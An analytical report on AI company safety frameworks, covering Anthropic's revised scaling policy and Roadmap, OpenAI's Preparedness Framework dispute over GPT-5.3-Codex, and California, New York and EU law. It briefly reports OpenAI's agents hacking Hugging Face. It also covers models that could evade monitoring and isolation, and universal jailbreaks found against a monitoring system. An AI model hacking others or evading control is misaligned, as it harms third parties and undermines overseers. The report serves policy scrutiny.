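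Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He wrote that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones. He accepted that people could easily have thought the company was "binding ourselves to the mast". Another defence, in the LessWrong discussion, was that such commitments had always been meant to lead to regulation and had generally come with escape clauses. But an earlier definition quoted there also included a promise to delay development or deployment "if needed".

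His better argument is that the old policy put pressure on staff to find their models harmless, and that without the pause they can describe a model's abilities more candidly.

Anthropic still promises to delay under some conditions. It will hold back if it has a model that can dramatically speed up AI research, or is about to have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow. It will also hold back if every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures and Anthropic's are worse. Neither promise covers a close race between companies with imperfect safeguards, which is roughly the race that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes him as writing that the leading American companies "are rarely more than a few months apart".

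### The objections

Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but came to prefer it to the alternatives. In their view, Anthropic could have honored its commitment to pause and fallen behind, or used the escape clause, which would have tempted the company to understate the risk it was adding. They thought it was better for Anthropic to admit that it would not pause alone. They also valued the new Risk Reports, published every three to six months, in which Anthropic has to explain why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. These reports can cover models the company uses only internally.

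They still had serious complaints. Releasing a model after promising to pause attracts more attention than publishing a report that concedes the risk is high. They said Anthropic had let people believe that the pause was binding. It could have promised a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, or a board vote before releasing its most capable models, and neither promise would have depended on competitors. And if only regulation could solve the problem, they thought Anthropic should have been campaigning harder for it.

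Anthropic has since done more on that last point. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by its chief executive, outlines a law with compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and limits on how fast AI may improve itself. GovAI researchers also feared that other developers would weaken their promises without offering anything in return. By July, the AI Safety Index's reviewers had found that three other leading developers had loosened promises to pause, though competition could have pushed all four companies in the same direction.

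Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, was harsher. He wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that there were now "no commitments, only statements of intent", and that people would have to decide whether they trusted the company's leaders. He conceded that Anthropic had technically reserved the right to change the policy, and he preferred that it end the experiment openly rather than pretend it was working. But he thought the old policy had improved safety because Anthropic treated breaking it as a serious matter. In a second post, he added that many people had relied on the old promises when making important decisions.

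Some of the people who bear this cost presumably work at Anthropic. Amodei writes that many recruits joined because the company was known for some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the employers they turned down that this was the reason. If the company later drops the practice, those employees have already given up the other job.

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research group, organised a public statement in November 2026 that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Its central charge was that the company warns about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, according to *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, November 2026). The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision to drop the unilateral pause, and counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. Hendrycks, one of the center's directors, also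 advises xAI, which is a reason to check the charge against Anthropic's own documents. Anthropic did drop the pause, and it does describe AI as a growing part of its research. The statement's wording does not establish whether that makes Anthropic less safe than its rivals.

### The Roadmap as a record of self-grading

Anthropic has replaced the gate with the dated goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap. It describes these as public goals that it will openly grade, not as "hard commitments". By December 2026, it had closed seven of them.

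| Goal | First due date | What Anthropic recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Report on how long to keep customers' data | 1 April 2026 | Finished on 29 March |
| Start ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | Done by 2 April |
| Phase 1 of the extreme-security study | 15 May 2026 | Moved to 30 September, then completed |
| Proposals for policymakers | 1 July 2026 | Done by 8 July |
| Prototype to verify which model produced an answer | 30 September 2026 | Completed |
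| Training and testing Claude against its constitution | 1 October 2026 | Retired on 19 October, partly done |
| Automated search for ways around safeguards | 1 January 2027 | Completed on 6 October |

This is a better record than most developers offer, and readers can check it against the archive of old wording. The details of each grade matter more than the number of goals completed.

The extreme-security study explores what would happen if Anthropic worked under conditions meant to defeat the world's best-funded attackers, with isolated networks and tight physical controls. Phase 1 was only an inventory of the components needed and a first analysis of costs and timelines. On 5 May, when the company moved the deadline, it said it had become sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years, the period in which it thinks powerful AI may arrive. By October it had an inventory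 and had built trial environments to measure how much the restrictions slowed people down. It had not concentrated on physical security, "in favor of other work", but judged that it had "broadly achieved the substantive components".

Anthropic has committed to avoid making its goals less ambitious "because we simply can't execute". The delay did not break that commitment, because Anthropic explained it as a choice to put staff on more valuable security work. But a company short of staff can nearly always explain a delay this way. Defence programmes take a similar step, called rebaselining, when they replace the approved cost and schedule with a costlier or later one, and the project then counts as on plan again.

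As part of its alignment goal, since retired, Anthropic kept the constitution, its public document on how Claude should behave, up to date. It also regularly tested models against the constitution, using interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, in those tests. Its stress-testing fell short, even though this belonged to the part of the goal in which the company had expressed high confidence.

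The abandoned check of training data is harder to judge. Claude checked the data for flagrant conflicts with the constitution that it could detect. A later repeat also found nothing, which is decent evidence that the check added little, but it cannot rule out problems that Claude is unable to see. Anthropic had also loosened one part of the goal in July. It had first promised to update the public constitution within 90 days of a relevant internal change, but the revised goal counted the 90 days from the use or release of a model trained on the new text, which can be considerably later. When Anthropic retired the goal, alignment became the only one of the Roadmap's four subject areas without a dated goal of its own.

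The goal that Anthropic met early had the clearest test. It required an automated system to match the hundreds of participants in the company's bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding weaknesses. Anthropic compared the two on eight questions for each of three generations of the classifiers that guard against biological weapons. The system beat the best human entry in 23 of the 24 comparisons and matched it in the other, taking one or two days where the bounty had taken weeks or months. Anthropic ran and graded the comparison itself, but the goal did at least specify whom the system had to match, and the margin was large.

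Four of the remaining goals fall due within a month of each other:

- a proposal on how governments can support evaluators who work inside AI companies, by 15 December 2026
- automated investigations of misuse, initially of possible cyber attacks on some of its products, by 1 January 2027
- a central record of all critical AI development, which AI will search for security threats and for misconduct by staff or by the models themselves, also by 1 January
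- a policy framework on the pace of AI development, by 15 January

Anthropic has allowed itself to meet the last of these by publishing an explanation of why it decided not to make a proposal. It made the same kind of promise about data retention, saying it would either set a new goal within six weeks or announce that it would not. It announced on time that it would not set one. A company can hardly break a promise of this kind. Readers get an explanation by a known date, but no assurance that the work will happen.

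### Who can see the full version and who can object

Anthropic removes some details from the public Roadmap to protect trade secrets and avoid helping attackers. All full-time employees, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust get the full text. Fewer people see the complete Risk Reports. Before July 2026, the company shared those with all staff who had regular clearance. Since then, it has had to share them with at least 200 employees. The others get a version with minimal redactions.

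Staff can report a suspected breach of the policy, anonymously if they wish, to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to an executive who does not answer to that officer. Anthropic promises to protect them from retaliation and not to impose non-disparagement terms that stop them from raising safety concerns in public. These promises improve on the agreements that silenced OpenAI's departing researchers in 2024. But employees can only report breaches of the current policy, so if the board removes a requirement first, failing to meet it is no longer a breach. Missing a Roadmap goal is not obviously a breach either, because the policy requires Anthropic to maintain the Roadmap and report on it, but not to reach its goals.

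The trust can demand an outside review of a Risk Report, and it must approve the reviewers. The board and the trust must also both approve any report in which Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that competitors are dangerous too. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the company's share prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

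Outside reviewers can object in public but cannot block the developer's decisions. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. Customers and the public have no formal way to object.

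### The threshold Anthropic met in November 2026

On 10 November 2026, nine days before its shares began trading, Anthropic disclosed in an amendment to its prospectus that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, checked the company's newsroom and policy page and found no separate announcement.

Anthropic meets this threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI helps to double the pace of progress. The second test is demanding because progress compounds. If the company's effective computing power normally grows ninefold in a year, at double the pace it would grow 81-fold, as much as in two normal years. To meet the threshold this way, the company must "observe or expect" such a doubling, AI must plausibly account for much of it, and the trend must look likely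 to accelerate further.

Anthropic based its decision on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had reported in a system card that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner notes that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research.

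The evidence was close to the threshold. Anthropic's August Risk Report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two, and METR calculated from figures in the private version that it was 1.97. METR thought Anthropic might already have crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the researchers involved at both organizations thought it probably had not. Over the following months, METR examined internal data and interviewed staff. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reported METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. METR is funded by donations, though AI companies give it free use of their models. It could not publish some of the forecasts it had seen, so outsiders cannot check the expectation behind Anthropic's decision.

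Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, had predicted that a developer whose model technically crossed a threshold without seeming harmful would change the threshold or find a way to ignore it. Anthropic had narrowed the definition on 8 July, so that steady or slowing progress would not count even if it would have been much slower without AI. But in November the company declared the threshold met before it was sure it had observed the doubling. We would expect this from Karnofsky's argument, because the declaration no longer obliged the company to pause. A company that misleads investors in a prospectus also faces legal risks, which give it a strong reason to be candid.

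The policy lists what Anthropic will do at this threshold. The company has not publicly said whether it has met each duty, but its Roadmap entries of 19 October give some indication of its progress three weeks before the declaration.

| Planned measure | Position on 19 October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Complete ambitious security projects | Two completed, with little work on physical security |
| Record and monitor all critical AI development | Unfinished, due 1 January 2027 |
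| Test models' alignment systematically, and test the testing methods | Under way, with less stress-testing than intended |
| Find weaknesses in safeguards better than the bug bounty does | Achieved for biological weapons |
| Report on all of this, with outside review | Still to come |

Anthropic had done only some of what it planned when it declared the threshold met. This did not breach the policy, because the policy sets no deadline for these measures and does not require training to wait for them. In the Roadmap, the company wrote only that it expected to have accomplished "most of the goals" by the time AI could dramatically accelerate research.

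Anthropic must commission a full outside review whenever a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses this threshold. But the company declared the threshold met because of its overall progress and models it had not yet built, so it could argue that no existing model qualifies. The next Risk Report, due by February 2027, will show how Anthropic interprets the rule.

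Anthropic did slow down, although none of these duties required it to. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that it had also paused the general release of new advanced models. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay.

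Customers will wait longer for the new model, but the company's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. Rumours of a breakthrough in code-breaking had circulated that weekend and may have contributed to the rise, but investors did not punish the company. That weakens the case that slowing down alone puts a developer at too great a disadvantage, but does not refute it, because a six-week delay is a much smaller sacrifice than an open-ended pause. Amodei also proposed that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait itself, and it can end either measure whenever it chooses.

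### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's framework still has a release gate, but the April 2025 version allows the company to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. As with the footnote in Anthropic's old policy, the company itself decides whether to apply an exception that would benefit it.

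OpenAI also undertook to review the framework at least once a year. It promised changes in August 2026, sixteen months after publishing that version. The gap is not proof of a missed review, because a company can review a document privately and leave it alone. But the dispute over its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex fell within that gap, and the annual review due by April 2026 was the obvious occasion to clarify the wording that OpenAI had called ambiguous. (OpenAI also has a separate, narrower framework for complying with the law.)

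Readers can see which promises Anthropic has removed from its policy by comparing two versions line by line. This comparison can't reveal when a company keeps the wording but interprets it more narrowly. The disagreement over the coding model became known only after people were already using it.

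## Safety frameworks enforced by law

OpenAI released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, five weeks after California gained the power to fine large developers for breaking their own safety frameworks. Within days, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its framework. The dispute is the best available test of what changes when a voluntary promise becomes a legal duty.

### How SB 53 works

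California's power to enforce safety frameworks comes from the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53 (reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Governor Gavin Newsom signed the act a year after vetoing a bill that would have required developers to test some models before release. SB 53 lets developers set their own tests and safeguards but requires them to follow the ones they choose.

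The law covers any company that has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting later fine-tuning. Most of the duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", a covered company that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

A large developer must publish a framework on how it manages catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. The framework must cover ten subjects, including danger thresholds, safeguards, outside assessors and models used only inside the company, but the developer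 need only describe its approach to each. The law sets no minimum standard for thresholds or safeguards, and no conditions of its own for releasing a model.

The developer must then "comply with" the framework, but it can change the framework at any time without needing outside approval. After a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification, so the public may learn of a weaker commitment up to a month after it takes effect. Anthropic's voluntary policy is stricter, requiring publication by the day a new version takes effect.

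SB 53 has a firmer rule for system cards. A developer must publish its report on a new or substantially modified model by the time it releases the model, and a large developer must include summaries of its risk assessments and their results. Google would now risk a penalty if it released a model like Gemini 2.5 Pro and told reporters that the card was "forthcoming."

Under SB 53, only the attorney general can sue for a penalty. The amount depends on severity and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. The law sets no higher rate for repeat offenders. People harmed by a breach cannot sue under SB 53, but they keep any rights they have under other laws.

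Gallagher reported that Anthropic's revenue was approaching $20 billion a year in early 2026. At that rate, the company took in $1 million, the maximum fine for one violation, every 26 minutes, and its sales have presumably grown since. A company with revenue of $500 million a year, just below the law's cut-off, would take about 17 hours to bring in that much. Total fines could be higher if the attorney general proved many violations, but the law does not specify how to count them. Releasing one model without a promised safeguard might be one violation, or one for every day the safeguard is missing. To fine a company with $20 billion in annual revenue 1% of that amount, the state would have to prove 200 violations and win the maximum fine for each.

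The state would also have to find violations. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, points out that the law provides no systematic way to check whether companies follow their frameworks, so the state has to rely on press reports, tips from staff and the attorney general's own suspicions.

The law protects employees who manage severe risks when they report a violation to the attorney general. A developer may not use a contract to stop them from reporting, and may not retaliate against them if they do. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the developer needs clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. The public will see little of what employees report, because the reports are exempt from California's public records law. The attorney general's first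 anonymised summary of the reports is due on 1 January 2027.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex "High" for cybersecurity because it was the first model to pass the company's thresholds on all three of its hacking tests. The company wrote in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the "High" level, but was taking a precautionary approach because it could not rule this out.

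OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a table that lists two risks of a High model and the safeguards required. The first risk is that attackers could use the model to automate and scale up cyberattacks. The second is that a model that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction, could get around OpenAI's monitoring and isolation and so undermine its control of every other risk. The listed safeguards do not mention autonomy. They require strong security, protection against misuse before outside release, and protection against misalignment (the model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) before "large-scale internal deployment".

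The Midas Project read the safeguards column literally, so the High rating alone was enough to require the safeguards. OpenAI called the wording ambiguous and applied the autonomy condition from the risk column to the safeguards column as well. It promised to state its intended meaning more clearly in a later version.

A separate table in the framework, on long-range autonomy, gives OpenAI's reading some support. It calls for a report on misalignment safeguards when an autonomous model is also High in any tracked field. If a High rating in cybersecurity were enough by itself to require those safeguards, this rule would add nothing for cybersecurity. But it would still add a requirement for biology, where a High rating alone doesn't require misalignment safeguards, so the Midas Project's reading is also consistent with both tables. It is also the more natural reading of a list headed as safeguards.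 Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, wrote on X that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

There is much less dispute about whether OpenAI had adequate safeguards. The company had been monitoring its internal use of Codex for five months, but only after the fact. It conceded in the system card that this would not meet the standard for a safeguards report on internal deployment. Its defence therefore depends on the claim that the requirement never applied.

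That claim depends on the model lacking long-range autonomy. Without a robust test for it, OpenAI relied on indirect tests and the judgement of its own experts. The Midas Project replied that a less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI's system card also records that testers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw GPT-5.3-Codex still producing new results after tens of hours of analysis. This does not prove that the model could run a whole cyberattack without direction. Still, OpenAI applied caution unevenly. It treated the model as having dangerous hacking ability because it could not rule that out, but proceeded as though the model lacked long-range autonomy even though it could not properly measure it.

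A prosecutor would have even more trouble with the safeguards that OpenAI did apply. The framework requires protections against misuse that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Outside testers hired to attack one of the model's monitoring systems found six complete universal jailbreaks, prompting methods that defeated it on every sample request. The UK AI Security Institute developed another in about ten hours. OpenAI judged the overall risk acceptable because it had other layers of protection and could ban users it caught. It may have been right, but a court would struggle to decide when protections are insufficient under a standard that OpenAI wrote.

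California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has not resolved the question. In February his office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The office was "beefing up" its AI expertise that month, according to The Star's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). It later opened a formal investigation into the intrusion at Hugging Face. His office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced a subpoena to OpenAI at the end of September.

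In mid-November Bonta sued OpenAI. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) describes the suit as a response to cybersecurity incidents and accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public. No court has ruled on what the framework required of GPT-5.3-Codex. The delay does OpenAI little harm, because the company could release the model in February and argue about the safeguard afterwards.

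### Writing a second, weaker framework

If a company can be fined for breaking its framework, the easiest way to avoid the fine may be to promise less. On 28 May 2026, less than four months after the Codex release, OpenAI published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and designated it as the one SB 53 requires the company to follow. OpenAI also uses it to meet obligations in Europe. OpenAI (2026) said the older Preparedness Framework remains "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond the law.

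Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that follows OpenAI's restructuring, called the new framework "watered-down" and listed what it left out. However, the new framework is broader in a few places.

| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Severe harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage |
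| Main risks | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Adds nuclear and radiological weapons, manipulation and loss of control |
| Model at the most dangerous level | Halt development until the company has specified adequate safeguards | No stated duty to halt development |
| Model with High hacking ability | Specific safeguards, including against misalignment | "Appropriate" safeguards |
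| Outside experts | Work with them on tests of models and safeguards | OpenAI "may solicit" their input |
| Models used internally | Covered | Covered "in some cases" |

The new framework still bars OpenAI from deploying a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, but OpenAI decides what is acceptable. The framework's second tier for hacking ability closely follows the old definition of High but omits the list of safeguards attached to it. The legal framework also leaves out the sentence that caused the February argument. If a model like GPT-5.3-Codex reached the second tier today, the Midas Project could not quote a clause in that framework that clearly required protection against misalignment.

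OpenAI cannot ignore the older framework entirely, because SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. If OpenAI publicly claimed to have followed the Preparedness Framework when it had not, the attorney general could sue over the statement. But the law excuses a statement that was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances, and a plausible claim of ambiguity would help OpenAI show both.

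Anthropic had already separated its legal duties from its voluntary ones. On 19 December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, it published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet the law's requirements. It said its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and reflect its view of best practice, even where that went beyond the law. Gallagher found the compliance document significantly thinner than the policy, with levels of risk but no binding safeguards for them. She also argues that auditing it would achieve little, because Anthropic wrote it to be easy to pass.

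Anthropic wrote its compliance document before anyone had accused a company of breaking SB 53, so the Codex dispute cannot explain the whole pattern. A company has innocent reasons to keep a voluntary policy separate from its compliance document. The legal definitions of risk differ from its own, and its lawyers would be reluctant to let engineers publish an ambitious goal if missing it were illegal. The voluntary policy lets the company publish a goal it might otherwise drop, though the public cannot enforce it.

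When Anthropic published its compliance framework, it said SB 53 ensured that companies could not abandon their safety practices "quietly". Two months later, it openly dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally from its voluntary policy. Even if that policy had been the framework that SB 53 requires, the law would have allowed the change as long as Anthropic published its reasons within 30 days.

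The pattern may not extend to every developer. Gallagher describes no second document at Google or xAI, and the promises she accuses them of evading or breaking come from their main frameworks. Two companies with separate legal documents are enough to show that the incentive exists, but too few to show how much it affects the industry.

Gallagher proposes that someone other than the developers write the minimum standards. In American accounting, an independent board sets the rules for company accounts, and a federal regulator oversees the board. She also reports the opposing view of Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, that SB 53's lack of prescription is arguably a strength because lawmakers cannot define the best practices in such a fast-moving field. Ball's argument is a good one against putting detailed tests into a statute, but it is weaker as a case for letting each developer choose the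 standard by which the state will judge it.

### OpenAI's case for a tougher law

On 21 August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, the company had fought the earlier bill that Newsom vetoed and had not supported SB 53 until after he signed it. OpenAI now wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development and a requirement that developers monitor models during training and testing for serious incidents, such as a model breaching another company's security and compromising its confidential information.

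The Hugging Face intrusion, in which OpenAI's agents hacked another company, had exposed the gap in SB 53's duty to report. The law counts a loss of control as a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or bodily injury, and its other definitions of the term leave out ordinary data breaches. OpenAI disclosed the intrusion, but SB 53 did not require it to.

OpenAI also had a commercial reason to want the change. It said its new protections had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" (quoted in Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). A law would impose similar costs and delays on its rivals, which is the usual way to solve the collective-action problem that Anthropic cited when it dropped its pause.

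Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, warned that the same rules could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors, which would have to hire safety staff and buy monitoring technology. He accepted that the protections might be necessary even if they benefited OpenAI. OpenAI had made a similar argument to Newsom a year earlier, when it wanted fewer state rules. Lawmakers could limit the burden on smaller companies by applying the new duties only above the existing revenue threshold.

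A duty to monitor training would differ from most of SB 53 because a developer could not remove it by editing its own framework. Calvin, who had rejected OpenAI's reading of the Codex clause, welcomed the proposal. He thought it useful for OpenAI to tell policymakers that a model can be dangerous before release. But the request came in the last days of California's legislative session, and OpenAI did not say whether it would carry out the monitoring if the amendments failed.

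OpenAI had also been lobbying for a national law. In June it proposed a federal framework that would build on SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and an Illinois bill, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic governance of frontier AI a markup*. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said in August that such a law should include mandatory safety standards and a mechanism for pausing development. A weaker federal law could leave the public with less protection than it has now, because SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it.

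### New York and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act also requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. A new state office will assess the developers. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

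The resemblance to California's law reflects which state bills succeeded. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the strictest state proposals won little support, while modest ones that mirrored what companies already did became law. Such laws are easier to pass and to obey, but a developer can satisfy much of what they require by continuing as before.

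The European Union's AI Act instead requires a company that provides a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" to evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and secure it against theft. The Act presumes such a risk once training exceeds 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Companies can demonstrate compliance by signing a Code of Practice and following a framework they write under it. OpenAI's new document also serves this purpose. But because the underlying duty is in the Act, the European Commission can find a company's safeguards inadequate even if the company did everything in its own framework. Companies therefore have less to gain from writing a weak one.

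| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central duty | Publish a framework and follow it | Publish a framework and follow it | Assess and reduce systemic risk |
| Who enforces it | Attorney general | Attorney general | European Commission |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
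| Largest single fine on turnover of $20 billion | $1 million | $3 million | $600 million |
| Fines possible from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2026 |

Only the European fine is large enough to be comparable to the money at stake in a release. The developer in the earlier example stood to lose at most $300 million by waiting three months for its safeguard. Waiting would be cheaper than a guaranteed $600 million fine, but a $3 million fine would cost only about as much as one day's delay. The Commission is unlikely to impose the maximum for a first or minor breach, and it had not fined any developer under these powers by early December 2026.

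### When lawmakers miss their own dates

Lawmakers also fall behind schedule, and who benefits depends on whether companies' legal duties are postponed too. Colorado legislators postponed the start of companies' duties under the state's AI law from 1 February to 30 June 2026. The law requires companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination when they use AI in decisions about jobs, loans and housing. O'Melveny's *California Enacts First-of-its-Kind AI Safety Regulation* (2025) warned that further amendments could delay it again. The postponement spared companies the expense of compliance for at least five months, while applicants and tenants went without the law's protection. The public is similarly unprotected when a developer releases a model before its promised safeguard is ready.

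The EU's Code of Practice was due by 2 May 2025, but the European Commission did not publish it until 10 July. The legal duties still began on 2 August, so developers had 23 days to study the final text instead of three months. The Commission could not fine them for another year, which eased the pressure, but during that year a developer that spent money on complying early had no protection against a rival that waited.

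## OpenAI's agreement with California and Delaware

In October 2025 OpenAI made a set of promises to the attorneys general of California and Delaware because it needed both states' consent. OpenAI cannot rewrite these promises alone, whereas developers can rewrite their own safety frameworks.

OpenAI began as a non-profit, which came to control the business that sells ChatGPT. It wanted to turn that business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter commits it to a public purpose, and to remove the cap on investors' profits. The attorneys general of California and Delaware supervise charities and protect their assets, so either could have challenged the plan in court. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said his office had investigated for a year and a half and won concessions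 on safety.

The California Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), dated 27 October, sets out the terms on which the state agreed not to object. Delaware issued a parallel Statement of No Objection. Not For Private Gain found that almost every promise in the California text has a matching paragraph in Delaware's, apart from the promise to keep OpenAI's headquarters in California.

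The states' consent was valuable to OpenAI, which raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion five months later. In *Built to benefit everyone*, OpenAI said that the talks had led it to make several changes and that no other company in the industry had stronger mission-focused governance. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) counted 20 concessions and called the result "a substantial improvement" on the original plan, but said it was still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission.

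### Safety decisions and the power to halt a release

The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can remove them. On safety and security matters, the directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AI that outperforms people at most valuable work) benefits all of humanity. They have promised not to consider shareholders' financial interests, which an ordinary board could weigh against a safety concern.

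It would be hard to prove that the directors had broken this promise. Sales pay for research, and OpenAI believes its research will benefit humanity, so a director can argue for an early release without mentioning shareholders. The mission statement doesn't mention safety. Alnoor Ebrahim of Tufts University told Fortune (2026) that this omission will make it hard to hold the boards accountable for safety. OpenAI also hasn't published its definition of a "safety and security" decision.

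The non-profit's Safety and Security Committee can require OpenAI to reduce a risk, and it can halt a release even when the model is within the company's own risk thresholds. Management does not control this power. The committee could have held back GPT-5.3-Codex, whichever reading of the framework was right in the dispute over that model. Its chair, Zico Kolter, may attend the company's board meetings but may not be a director of the company. OpenAI must notify Bonta's office before it materially changes the committee's authority.

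Kolter testified in May 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models". On many other occasions, its requests for more data before a final review caused delays. He said the company had not pushed back. This is the best evidence that the committee's oversight works, but OpenAI has not disclosed which models the committee delayed, or why. The committee has had its powers since September 2024, so the agreement may only have preserved an existing check.

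The delays are nevertheless a counterexample to a broad claim by Maroussia Lévesque, a law professor at Queen's University in Canada. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) compares the legal structures of leading AI companies and argues that all of them end up favouring financial interest when it conflicts with other goals. But two formal requests can't refute a claim about a whole industry, particularly if the delays were short and cheap.

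The committee consists of part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that anyone on the non-profit's staff works on overseeing the company. The non-profit's board could demand a proper oversight staff, because the company has promised to provide whatever staff and resources the non-profit reasonably needs, free of charge, and the board decides if the two disagree. But Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, described the non-profit at the same trial as a "grantmaking organization" and the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". If the rest of the non-profit's board sees its role the same way, it is unlikely to ask for many safety staff.

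### The second director and the annual report

The two boards have almost the same members, so most of the people who oversee the company for the non-profit also run it. To reduce the overlap, OpenAI promised that within a year at least one director besides Kolter would serve only on the non-profit's board. The overlap grew at first, because in July 2026 OpenAI appointed two bank executives to both boards. That left Kolter as the only one of the non-profit's ten directors without a seat on the company's board.

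On 9 September, between six and seven weeks before the deadline, OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, to the non-profit's board but not the company's. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment of the agreement's first year, concedes that the appointment met the requirement but suggests that OpenAI made it for publicity during the uproar over its safety record. The motive matters less than the board's makeup, because nine of the eleven non-profit directors still sit on both boards and can easily outvote the two independent ones.

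The memorandum refers to "at least one current NFP director", meaning a director of the non-profit. One could read this as a promise to remove an existing director from the company's board, which would have reduced the overlap more than adding a new person did. Even the critics have not insisted on that reading.

The company also promised to publish a report at least once a year that demonstrates progress towards its mission. It had published none by early September 2026, according to Not For Private Gain, which expected the first one soon because the restructuring had closed in late October 2025. The memorandum gives no calendar date, though the natural reading is that OpenAI had to publish a report by the first anniversary of the restructuring. The memorandum also doesn't require the report to cover safety, so OpenAI could report only on the non-profit's grants for medical research and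 still claim to have shown progress.

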